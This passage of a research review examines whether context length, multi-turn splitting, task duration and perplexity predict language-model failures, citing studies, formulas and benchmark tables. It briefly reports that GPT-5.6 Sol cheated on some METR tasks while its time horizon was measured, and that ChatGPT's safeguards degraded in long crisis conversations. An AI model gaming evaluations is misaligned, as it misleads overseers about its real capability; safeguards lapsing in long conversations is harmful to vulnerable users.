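The losses for neutral and masked filler are for random numbers, and the accuracy for competing filler covers lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Three of the other models also lost almost no accuracy with neutral filler up to 4,000 tokens. The exception was OLMo-2-1B, with 91% accuracy at 2,048 tokens.

Liu drew the nouns in the competing sentences at random from a list of 51, so some of these sentences gave the river a different code. These contradictions caused nearly all of the drop in accuracy. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97% to 100% without a contradiction and 25% to 52% with at least one. Adding as many as five sentences about other nouns barely changed accuracy.

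These are only partly the model's failures. Nothing in the context marks 4821 as the right code, so when another sentence gives a different code, even a perfect reader can only guess. A reader who gave two codes equal probability would have a loss of 0.69, while Qwen2.5-1.5B had a loss of 1.37. Contexts of 32,768 tokens contained about 50 rival codes on average. An equal split among them would give a loss of about 3.9, compared with the model's 4.76. Much of the measured loss comes from ambiguity that no reader could resolve, and the rest comes from the model favouring the wrong codes.

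A contradiction in the context is still a useful warning condition, because the answer is likely to be wrong regardless of what is at fault. If half of the contexts contained a contradiction, using its presence to predict wrong answers would give an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.90 at these accuracies. Software would have to find the contradictions first, which is harder than counting tokens but does not require access to the model's internals.

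Contradictions also occur in ordinary use. In *The State of Context Engineering*, Breunig (2026) uses "context clash" for tool results, instructions and other material that conflict with each other. For example, a search tool might return both the old and the new version of a company's travel policy. Breunig also describes how a single wrong belief can persist. While playing a Pokémon game in which a guard wants a drink, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent many hours looking for tea, which the guard wants only in the 2004 remake.

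### Attention on the evidence as a predictor

Liu also recorded how much attention the evidence received. Each layer of a model runs several attention calculations in parallel, known as heads. For each model, Liu picked the eight heads that attended most to the evidence when there was no filler. The measured value of a* is the average attention from the last token of the question to the evidence across these eight heads.

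Across 126,473 trials, the attention measure, the logarithm of 1/a*, explained 35% to 58% of the variance in loss, depending on the model, and the logarithm of the context length explained 2% to 8%. These trials all had between 512 and 2,048 tokens, a narrow range for detecting an effect of length. But for two models that Liu also tested between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, attention explained 32% and 33% of the variance, and length explained 2% and 3%. The percentages also depend on how many contexts Liu filled with rival sentences, since these caused most of the variance. In contexts without contradictions, attention explained only 2% to 10%.

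In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until a* fell to a threshold of about 0.35, then rose steeply, so the model could lose about half of its usual attention to the evidence without harm. A threshold is convenient for setting an alarm, but the other models had different thresholds.

Using a* as a live warning is difficult because someone has to know which sentence is the evidence, so the method is better suited to finding out afterwards why a model failed. Liu knew which sentence it was from having inserted it, but a user who knew where the answer was would rarely need to ask the model. A developer whose search tool supplies one key passage could track the attention to that passage, but only on a model with accessible internals, and the passage might be the wrong one. Liu also did not change the attention to see whether the answers changed, so low attention may accompany the failures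 without causing them.

### Whether masking measures length

Masked padding is the purest test of the claim that length alone does harm, because the model cannot read any of it. Liu repeated that experiment on MMLU with two other models and found a similar loss of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens. But in the search for the secret code, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 46 points at 32,000 tokens when the neutral filler was masked, and none when it could read the same filler. If length alone were the cause, the readable filler should have done at least as much harm.

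Liu's explanation is that masking leaves a long gap in the positions. The question is at position 30,000 with almost no unmasked text before it, a pattern that never occurs in the model's training. On this view, the masked experiment tests how a model handles unfamiliar input.

Long runs of spaces also seem to harm performance apart from the length they add. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral filler, and only 36.0% with 4,096 blank tokens. Du and colleagues chose blank padding because they expected it to distract the model least.

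These objections do not apply to the essay experiment, which padded the exam questions with readable, unrelated prose. Llama-3.1-8B lost 21 points on MMLU with only 7,500 tokens of this padding. Liu did not test readable filler on MMLU beyond about 4,000 tokens and accepts that length may still affect reasoning. The two sets of results are compatible if small models can find a plainly worded fact in a lot of neutral text but reason worse when that text is present. Some of the loss could also be specific to coherent prose, which Hong and colleagues found more harmful than the same sentences in random order. Running the MMLU questions with 30,000 tokens of shuffled prose would help settle this.

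### How far the effect persists in current models

The models in these experiments are small or old, and the newest models are much better at long inputs. The most widely reported test is MRCR v2 with eight needles. The model reads a long conversation containing eight nearly identical requests, such as requests for a poem on the same subject, and has to reproduce the answer to one of them, such as the third. The other seven answers could be mistaken for the correct one, but the order of the requests determines which is correct, so the task has none of the ambiguity of Liu's contradictions.

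The scores below for OpenAI's models are percentages. The GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scores come from a comparison by the software company CodingFleet, which took them from OpenAI. The others come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model.

| Model | 4,000 to 8,000 tokens | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.3 | – | 36.6 |
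| GPT-5.5 | 98.1 | – | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 91.5 | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100.0 | 96.3 |

Length was a strong warning condition for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. When a conversation contained eight identical requests, the model almost always picked the right one of the eight answers if the conversation was short, and usually failed if it was very long. The number of requests was the same at both lengths, so competing answers alone cannot explain the drop. It fits better with Hong and colleagues' finding that distractors do more damage as the input grows. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra showed almost no drop, and the programmer Willison (2026) commented in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the lasting problems with long inputs.

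Progress has been less regular elsewhere. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports scores at a million tokens of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. CodingFleet gives only 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, so a token limit that was safe for one version could have been far too high for the next. The companies' newest models are hard to compare because OpenAI published no MRCR scores for its competitors' latest models, and Anthropic's system card for its September 2026 models lists only one test under long context, ProgramBench.

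Harder tasks still show a decline. In GraphWalks, the model has to trace paths through a long list of links between points. Agentpedia, a website that summarises model releases, reports results from Anthropic's system card of June 2026. When the task was to search outwards from a starting point, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. However, as Hong and colleagues point out, a longer input here means a bigger network, so the task gets harder as the length increases. The effect of length can also depend on the question, since Mythos 5 still scored 97.5 at a million tokens on a simpler question about the same kind of network.

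Language models still often fail at work with long documents. MLCR-AA tests whether they can combine information from long, fragmented medical records. In the ranking by the independent tester Artificial Analysis (*MLCR-AA*), Claude Fable 5.2 had the best pass rate, at 43.9%. GPT-6 Astra passed 41.7%, despite its nearly perfect MRCR score. The test has no short versions of the same cases, so its results can't be used to separate failures caused by length from those caused by the medical content.

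For the best models, context length now only weakly predicts failure at finding information, at least up to half a million tokens. It is less clear whether length still predicts failure in reasoning, because none of these newer tests pads a fixed problem with irrelevant text the way Du and colleagues did. A separate study covering 172 billion tokens found that models fabricate more as the context grows.

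### Testing a model for length effects

The effect of context length varies so much between models and tasks that anyone using length as a warning has to measure the effect on their own model and kind of task. The following procedure separates the effect of length from that of content.

1. Collect a few hundred tasks, each with one passage that contains the necessary facts. Include mostly tasks that the model solves with this passage alone, since tasks that it always fails reveal nothing.
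2. Pad each task to several lengths that occur in actual use, such as 4,000, 32,000, 128,000 and 500,000 tokens. Keep the wording of the question and the relative position of the passage the same.
3. At each length, make one version with neutral filler and one with competing filler. Neutral filler should be readable text on another subject, preferably of two kinds, because coherent prose, random words and blank space have different effects.
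4. Keep the number of rival passages the same at every length. In Liu's experiment the contradictions multiplied as the context grew, which makes the effects of length and content hard to separate.
5. Make sure that the correct answer remains determinable. An outdated price list with a date on it is a fair rival, but two undated lists with different prices are not.
6. Record wrong answers, refusals and answers in the wrong format separately. Claude's score of 14.6% on MMLU is hard to interpret without this.

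The comparison should be between versions of the same task. If the model solves b tasks only without filler and c tasks only with it, out of n tasks, then

loss in accuracy = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

If a model attempts 400 tasks both with and without filler in the context, and solves 30 only without it and 10 only with it, its accuracy is 5 percentage points lower with filler, with a standard error of 1.6 points. The true loss is then probably between 2 and 8 points. A test with 50 tasks could easily miss an effect of this size.

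The right response depends on which version fails. If accuracy falls with neutral filler, the developer can limit the number of tokens or have the model copy out the relevant passages and start again. If it falls only with competing filler, the developer should remove duplicates and outdated versions, and shortening the input will help only if it happens to remove the competing filler. If it falls with neither, an alarm based on input length would mostly flag harmless inputs. The procedure does not cover long conversations, where performance can decline from turn to turn and the model's own earlier answers take up much of the context.

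## Long generations, long conversations and long tasks

A language model might make more mistakes as a run goes on, as people do during a long shift, even if the work stays the same. Padding experiments can't settle whether this happens, because they fill the context with text that somebody else wrote, while in a long run the model writes much of the context itself, including its own mistakes. The answer also depends partly on whether researchers measure the length of a run in tokens, conversation turns or the time a person would need for the same task.

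### The Fatigue Index

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, define cognitive fatigue as a progressive decline within a single run. Their Fatigue Index measures it while the model writes, using three signals:

- Prompt attention A is the share of the last layer's attention that goes to the first 64 tokens of the prompt.
- Drift D is the distance between the current hidden state and the hidden state at the end of the prompt.
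- Entropy E is the entropy of the next-token distribution.

Software turns each signal into a penalty between 0 and 1:

attention penalty = 1 − A

drift penalty = D / κ

entropy penalty = (3.8 − E) / 3.8 if E is below 3.8, 0 if E is between 3.8 and 5.0, and (E − 5.0) / β if E is above 5.0

Here κ and β are fixed scaling constants, whose values the paper leaves out. The index is a weighted sum:

FI = 0.40 × attention penalty + 0.25 × drift penalty + 0.35 × entropy penalty

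Suppose that at some token the prompt attention is 0.10, the drift is 80% of κ and the entropy is 1.9. The penalties are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50, so the index is 0.36 + 0.20 + 0.175, or about 0.74. An alarm switches on when the index rises above 0.50 and off when it falls below 0.40.

Marwah and colleagues set the weights by judgment instead of fitting them to data. They gave attention the largest weight because they expected it to matter most for following instructions.

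### What the index detects

The main test used answers to questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. An answer counted as a failure if it was in the most repetitive quarter, meaning repeated phrases made up at least 60% of its tokens.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fatigue Index | 0.976 |
| Entropy alone | 0.954 |
| Drift alone | 0.929 |
| Low prompt attention alone | 0.307 |

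These numbers are less impressive than they look. Once a model has started to repeat itself, the next token is easy to predict and entropy falls, so entropy partly measures the failure itself. The full index scores only 0.022 higher than entropy alone. Low attention to the prompt has an AUROC of 0.307, which means that attention to the prompt tended to be higher in the most repetitive answers. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts, yet the signal has the largest weight in the index.

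The index is also much weaker as a forecast. Its correlation with repetition on three sets of questions was 0.82 to 0.86 over whole answers, but only 0.38 to 0.43 over the first 20 tokens. Marwah and colleagues accept that the index tracks a decline and does not give strong early warnings. They also say it does not cover fabricated facts or failures to follow instructions unless these show up as repetition.

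Most of the experiments used OPT-2.7B, a small model from 2022, and no answer was longer than 120 tokens, or about 90 words. The experiments therefore hardly test the long runs that the word "fatigue" suggests.

The alarm would also be on most of the time. The average index was 0.81 to 0.83 on the three sets of questions. While the alarm is off, the index can't be above 0.50, and while it is on, the index can't be above 1. For an average of 0.82, the alarm therefore has to be on for at least

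(0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 64% of the time.

The true share is probably higher, because the average curve jumps within the first five tokens and then climbs towards 0.94. A quarter of the answers counted as failures, so an alarm that goes off in every answer has a precision of only 25%, the base rate.

Two features of the formula help explain the high readings. In a test with a context of 1,446 tokens, prompt attention was close to zero throughout. At that level, the attention penalty alone adds almost 0.40 to the index, so the index can hardly fall below the level at which the alarm switches off. The entropy band is also very high for ordinary text. If the unit is bits, an entropy of 3.8 is equivalent to choosing among about 14 equally likely tokens. A model that correctly completes "The capital of France is" with near certainty has an entropy near zero, so it gets almost the full entropy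 penalty. All nine models in the paper had an average entropy below the band.

*Chatsparent*, an earlier demonstration by some of the same researchers (Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues, 2026), gave very different readings. It used the same weights but a band of 1.5 to 3.0, and the index averaged 0.36 on one question. Remedies such as inserting the prompt again lowered the average to between 0.31 and 0.34, but the researchers did not measure whether the answer improved. The threshold would have to be reset for every model and kind of task.

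### Following instructions through a long answer

A better test of time on task would make each piece of work equally hard from beginning to end. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) did this by giving GPT-4o mini a meaningless list of words and a table of rules, each replacing one word with another. A replacement near the end of the list is no harder in itself than one at the start, and software can check every one. The experiment covered 2,958 requests, each with up to 10,240 words and 256 rules, and 642,430 replacements in total.

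Accuracy stayed level at the start of an answer and then fell steadily. Kutomanov modeled the odds of a correct replacement and estimated the following effects.

| Change | Odds of a correct replacement |
|---|---|
| Position in the answer doubles, after the level stretch | Divided by 14 |
| Length of the word list doubles, beyond about 270 words | Divided by 5 |
| Number of rules doubles | Divided by 1.5 |

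List length limits how accurate the model can be near the start of its answer. Further into the answer, accuracy depends mainly on position, and short and long lists give similar results.

The position effect is large. If the model got 99.9% of the replacements right around word 1,000, it would get 98.6% right around word 2,000, 83% around word 4,000 and 25% around word 8,000. This resembles human fatigue more than anything in the Fatigue Index experiments does, because the work stays the same while performance falls. But the cause may be different. The model might do worse because it gets further from the rules at the start of the prompt as it writes, and perhaps also because its earlier errors stay in the context.

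Kutomanov defines *instruction capacity* as the number of rules at which the model still makes a given share of replacements correctly, with every other load at its minimum. For GPT-4o mini it was 37 or 38 rules at 95% correct, but it fell to 18 or 19 when every word in the list needed replacing. Density matters more than the number of rules alone. With eight rules, the model made nearly all replacements correctly when the list had 64 different words, but only about half when the list had eight. In all nine requests with 256 rules, the answer's structure broke down completely.

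The number of instructions in a prompt is a convenient warning condition because a developer can count them before the model starts. But the limit of 37 rules applies to one small model from 2024 and to the simplest possible rules. There is no agreed way to work out how many word replacements an instruction such as "be polite but firm" counts as.

Earlier work that Kutomanov reviews suggests that long answers also go wrong on more realistic tasks. In LongGenBench, a test with answers of 16,000 tokens or more, models had to meet requirements at particular places in the text. They noticeably strayed from the instructions after about 4,000 tokens, and around 45% of the long answers became repetitive. Repetition is therefore a real failure of long outputs, although 120-token answers are poorly suited to studying it.

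### Tasks split across several messages

Users often explain what they want bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects performance by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one problem, the user first asks how much profit a friend made on a house, and later mentions the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the increase in value.

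The researchers prepared 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks and tested 15 models. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. Every model also got the original instruction in one message and, as a control, all the pieces together in one message. Ten runs per instruction produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test, had these scores out of 100.

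| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, splitting the instruction over several turns lowered scores by an average of 39% of their original value. Putting the same pieces in one message lowered them by only about 5%, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Context length probably doesn't explain it either, because most conversations fitted within 8,000 tokens. The scoring favoured the split conversations, since the model could answer after every turn and only its best attempt counted.

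Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues compared the 90th and 10th percentiles of the ten scores for each instruction. The 90th percentile fell by about 16%, but the gap between the two more than doubled, to around 50 points. A model that had just failed could often succeed in another run of the same conversation.

The number of turns is a weaker predictor than these results might suggest. In a separate experiment, Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. For GPT-4o, the gap between good and bad runs was 19 points with a single message, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. For GPT-4o mini, it was 32, 45 and 56. Much of the increase had appeared by the second turn, whereas an effect of conversation length would build up gradually. An incomplete first message is probably a more useful warning condition, and software could check for it before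 the model replies.

Laban and colleagues attribute the problem to the models' tendency to answer too early. A model guesses the missing details, writes a full solution and then keeps that solution even when the user supplies details that contradict the guess. Telling the models in advance that the instructions would arrive in pieces raised performance by only about 1%. Repeating all earlier pieces at every turn recovered 15% to 20% of the lost performance. The researchers advise users to collect the requirements into one message and start a new conversation with it.

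Newer models still have this weakness. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, down from 39%. Models improved most on Python tasks, where some lost only 10% to 20%. The simulated users never changed their minds, and Laban suspects that models do worse in real conversations.

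Other studies in Kutomanov's review did find a gradual decline over many turns. In SEQUOR, a test with 50-turn conversations, compliance with a single standing instruction fell by more than 11% from the first turn to the last, and compliance with several instructions at once fell by more than 38%. Replacing an instruction halfway through restored compliance to its initial level, although it then declined faster. The age of the instruction therefore seems to matter more than the length of the conversation.

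### Giving up in long searches

Agents that search the web can run for dozens of steps without user input. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how such runs end. They tested four large open-weight models on three sets of hard search questions, with a limit of 100 turns, and sorted the wrong answers by whether the model had sounded confident.

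Accuracy fell sharply as runs got longer. Short failed runs mostly ended in a confident wrong answer. In long ones, the model more often gave up or offered an answer it admitted it could not verify. It did so well before it ran out of context. On BrowseComp, one of the three sets, these two outcomes made up 53% of all runs for Qwen3.5 and 58% for GLM-4.7.

Hard questions take more searching, so difficulty could explain much of this. Xia and colleagues therefore ran every question five times and grouped the questions by success rate. Even on questions the model usually got right, many of its failures were runs where it gave up or gave an unsure wrong answer. The researchers also had a language model mark every step that repeated a failed attempt or made no progress. Runs with more of these steps ended in giving up or an unsure wrong answer more often than other runs of similar length, and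 longer runs did so more often than shorter runs with a similar share of these steps. So tracking an agent's recent lack of progress could improve predictions based on length alone.

Asking the model to keep searching barely helped. It lowered GLM-4.7's rate of these failures on BrowseComp from 58.2% to 57.8%. Shortening the context worked much better. The next table shows Qwen3.5's results on BrowseComp when it summarised its work each time the context reached a certain length.

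| Method | Correct | Gave up or unsure and wrong | Ran out of turns or context | Tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0% | 22 |
| Summary at 64,000 tokens | 45.0% | 20.2% | 16.0% | 42 |
| Summary at 48,000 tokens | 45.2% | 7.2% | 26.4% | 51 |
| Summary at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 58 |

Summaries raised accuracy by 10 to 12 percentage points, but the agent also made about two to three times as many tool calls, so some of the gain may come from the extra searching. Summarising earlier almost eliminated giving up, but most of those runs failed to finish. A monitor that counted only runs where the agent gave up would therefore greatly overstate the improvement.

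### Earlier errors as a cause of later ones

A failed search and a premature answer both stay in the context and can influence what the model writes next. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2026). They gave models a simple task, keeping a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and filled the earlier turns with a chosen share of wrong answers. At a given turn, models made more mistakes when the history contained more errors. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it.

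Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*, and it can look like fatigue even if length itself does no harm. Suppose a model makes an error on 1% of steps until its first error and on 5% of steps after that. After 100 steps, 63% of the runs will contain an error. The average error rate on the next step will then be

0.37 × 1% + 0.63 × 5% = 3.5%.

The average error rate has more than tripled, although a run without errors is still as reliable as it was at the start. An alarm based on the number of steps would also flag these runs without errors, whereas checking intermediate results would find the runs that are at risk. Removing only the wrong results from the context would also be a better remedy than removing everything.

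### Task length and the half-life of an agent

The most widely used measure of task length is the time a person would need. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long skilled people take to finish software and research tasks and then gives the same tasks to agents. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a very simple formula fitted METR's early results well. It assumes a constant *hazard rate*, which is the chance of failing in the next minute of work for an agent that has not failed yet. If h is the 50% time horizon and t is the length of the task, the probability of success is

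S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is also the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. An agent with a half-life of two hours has the following chances of success.

| Time a person would need | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 84% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 25% |
| 8 hours | 6% |

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. To find the longest task that an agent can do with a required probability p, a planner can rearrange the formula:

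t = h × log₂(1/p)

If an agent has a half-life of two hours, its chance of success halves with every two hours of task length. It can then achieve a 90% success rate only on tasks of up to about 18 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of less than two minutes. People therefore can't safely give an agent two hours of work just because its time horizon is two hours.

Ord proposes that a long task consists of many smaller ones and that failing any of them fails the whole task. Under this model, an agent that reaches the last ten minutes is as likely to fail in them as it was in the first ten. Long tasks fail more often only because they contain more chances to fail.

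Task length can still predict failure well. If the agent attempted each of the six lengths in the table equally often, the AUROC would be 0.85. This predictive power comes entirely from differences between tasks, so length can't show that a particular run is going wrong.

### Whether the risk changes during a task

The constant hazard was always an approximation. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it predicted that the length for 80% success would be 0.32 times the length for 50% success, and METR measured 0.25. A more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, lets the risk change:

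S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale. The hazard falls during the task if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1, which would be the equivalent of fatigue. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that later analyses found values of k between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and that Ord concluded in February 2026 that the hazard declines after all. If so, an agent becomes less likely to fail at any given moment the longer it has been working.

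Zhao objects that such curves cannot show what happens within a task, because every point on them comes from different tasks. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and eight hours on the other half, with a constant hazard in each group. When the groups are pooled, 42% of the agent's attempts would fail in the first hour, 23% of the remainder in the second hour and 13% of the remainder in the third. The risk seems to fall only because the agent has already failed most of the tasks with the short half-life. Differences in difficulty can also make harmless conditions look dangerous, but here they hide the fact that the risk within each group has not fallen.

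Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two. In this example, the agent succeeds on a one-hour task with probability 0.25 in one group and 0.92 in the other. Its probabilities of succeeding twice in a row are 0.06 and 0.84, which average 0.45, the same as its average success rate on a single attempt at a two-hour task. Zhao proves that, in general, when tasks have constant hazards, succeeding twice at length t is as likely as succeeding once at length 2t. The equivalent single task is shorter than 2t if the hazard rises within tasks and longer if it falls.

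Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older of two data sets, all five leading models showed signs of a rising hazard, even when the comparison used only runs made at different times. In the newer set, this was true of three of the five leading models that allowed such a comparison. When Zhao kept only tasks whose human times were measured rather than estimated, none of the ten leading models in that set showed a clear rise.

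Even a rising hazard might not mean that agents deteriorate, because difficulty for an agent may grow faster than the time a person needs. The argument also has to treat a four-hour task as two two-hour tasks of the same kind in a row, which it is not. Zhao concludes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths. Kutomanov's word lists come close to this, and the risk did rise over the course of those answers.

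Following runs step by step is more direct. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) estimates the hazard at each of up to 20 steps, which is the chance that an agent ends an episode at that step if it hasn't already done so. The same calculation works for failures. If 10 of 100 runs fail at the first step and 9 of the remaining 90 fail at the second, the hazard is 10% at both steps. The runs should be attempts at the same task to avoid the mixture problem.

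### Time horizons of current models

Time horizons have become hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Under the constant-hazard formula, the chance of success on a 12-hour task would be 21% at the lower end and 88% at the upper end, a range too wide to be much help in deciding whether to assign the task.

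One reason is a shortage of difficult tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that the newest models failed relatively few tasks in its collection. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks when METR tried to measure its time horizon. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

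METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were weaker at work that needs judgment. For example, METR's staff found none of the model-designed AI evaluations useful. A time horizon measured on programming tasks may therefore be far too optimistic for other work of the same length.

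The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. They found that difficulty for the AI hardly increased between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, so length is almost no help in predicting failure within that range. Beyond it, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time.

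The human times contain errors too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time was much more certain and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a planner needs the horizon itself, and the best way to get it is to record successes and failures on tasks like the ones the agent will do.

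### Limits that operators have set

Companies have limited conversation length without waiting for precise measurements. In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that sometimes became hostile or declared its love for users. Microsoft said that the chatbot could become repetitive or drift from the intended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions, and that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. It then limited conversations to five turns, after which users had to clear the context and start again. Microsoft reported that most people found answers within five turns and that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It began relaxing the limit within days.

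The cap was crude but easy to apply, and it applied the right remedy by forcing a fresh context. It also stopped many long conversations that were going well. Microsoft did not publish failure rates by turn, so outsiders can't tell how many bad replies the cap prevented for each harmless conversation it ended.

OpenAI described a more serious version of the problem in August 2025, after cases of people using ChatGPT during acute personal crises. It wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates the safeguards after many messages. OpenAI said it was working to make the safeguards reliable in long conversations.

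The company that made this admission has the best view of the data, but it gave no failure rate and no length at which the risk begins. The pattern resembles the slow loss of standing instructions over 50 turns more than the early loss that Laban and colleagues found, which a five-turn cap would mostly have missed. Suddenly ending a conversation may serve a person in crisis badly, so repeating the safety instructions or passing the conversation to a human would be safer than a reset.

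## Perplexity of the input and output

*Perplexity* measures how poorly a particular model predicts a text. It is an attractive warning condition because a model might do worse on text unlike its training data, and software can calculate a prompt's perplexity before the model writes anything.

### Calculating perplexity

If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens of a text, each based on the tokens before it, then

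perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N))

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.5 to the four tokens of a text. The product of these probabilities is 1/128, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 128, or about 3.4. Choosing each token from 3.4 equally likely options would give the same value. The lowest perplexity is 1, for a text that the model predicts with certainty. Unlike entropy, which is calculated from the probabilities of all possible next tokens, perplexity uses only the probabilities of the tokens that appear in the text.

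### Prompt, answer and reference answer

Researchers calculate the perplexity of the prompt, the model's own answer, or the reference answer, and a result for one may not hold for the others. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.3. If each name is one token, the model's own answer, Sydney, has a perplexity of 1.7, and the reference answer, Canberra, has a perplexity of 3.3. The prompt's perplexity depends only on how the user worded the question.

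| Text | When its perplexity is available | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Before the model writes | Predicting failures |
| Model's own answer | While or after the model writes | Finding doubtful answers |
| Reference answer | Only when someone has the correct answer | Comparing models |

The perplexity of a reference answer can't serve as a warning, and its correlation with accuracy sometimes results from how the test is scored. Some benchmarks compare the probabilities of whole answer options and count the most probable one as the model's choice. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between perplexity and accuracy on HellaSwag, which is scored this way, but only 0.20 on BoolQ, where the choice depends on a single token.

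### Familiar and unfamiliar wording

The case for using prompt perplexity to predict performance began with research on choosing instructions. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) collected about 100 or more wordings of the instruction for each of several tasks. They calculated each wording's average perplexity over 1,000 inputs and compared it with the model's performance.

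OPT-175B's accuracy at sorting news articles by topic rose from 40.9% to 71.2% when the question changed from "What is this piece of news regarding?" to "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Across all the wordings of this task, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77, so wordings more familiar to the model tended to work better. On film reviews, however, the correlation was 0.14. Choosing instructions with low perplexity raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points for OPT and 2.3 for another model, Bloom.

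Gonen and colleagues tested every wording on the same inputs, so differences in the difficulty of the inputs can't explain their result. But they predicted an instruction's average performance, and an average doesn't show which of the 1,000 answers will be wrong.

Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, had a model paraphrase school mathematics problems in common and in rare words. Three people checked that the meaning stayed the same, and about 740 pairs passed. The last column below gives the AUROC of rare wording as a warning condition, calculated from the accuracies on the two wordings.

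| Model | Accuracy, rare wording | Accuracy, common wording | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6% | 71.5% | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.7% | 68.7% | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 88.8% | 0.58 |

Rare wording lowered accuracy by about 8 points in all three models, each from 2024. It is still a poor predictor of failure, because when a model failed a problem in rare wording, it usually failed the same problem in common wording too.

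Perplexity seems to measure familiarity. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this with OLMo, a model with public training data. The perplexity of a statement correlated strongly with how often its word sequences appeared in that data. They also added typing errors, changed the word order or translated the statements. As perplexity rose, it became harder to tell true statements from false ones by reading the models' internal activations.

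However, stranger input does not always make models less accurate. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted spaces inside words and asked models to find information in the text. As they added more spaces, accuracy fell and then recovered. Gemini 3.0 Flash showed the same pattern on a mathematics test, but stronger models did not. Tong and colleagues varied the damage to the text rather than its perplexity, but their result is a reason to doubt that a single threshold for strangeness would predict failure.

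### Probable and improbable answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that training a model to predict the next word affects its behavior even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which have a simple rule, such as reversing a list of words.

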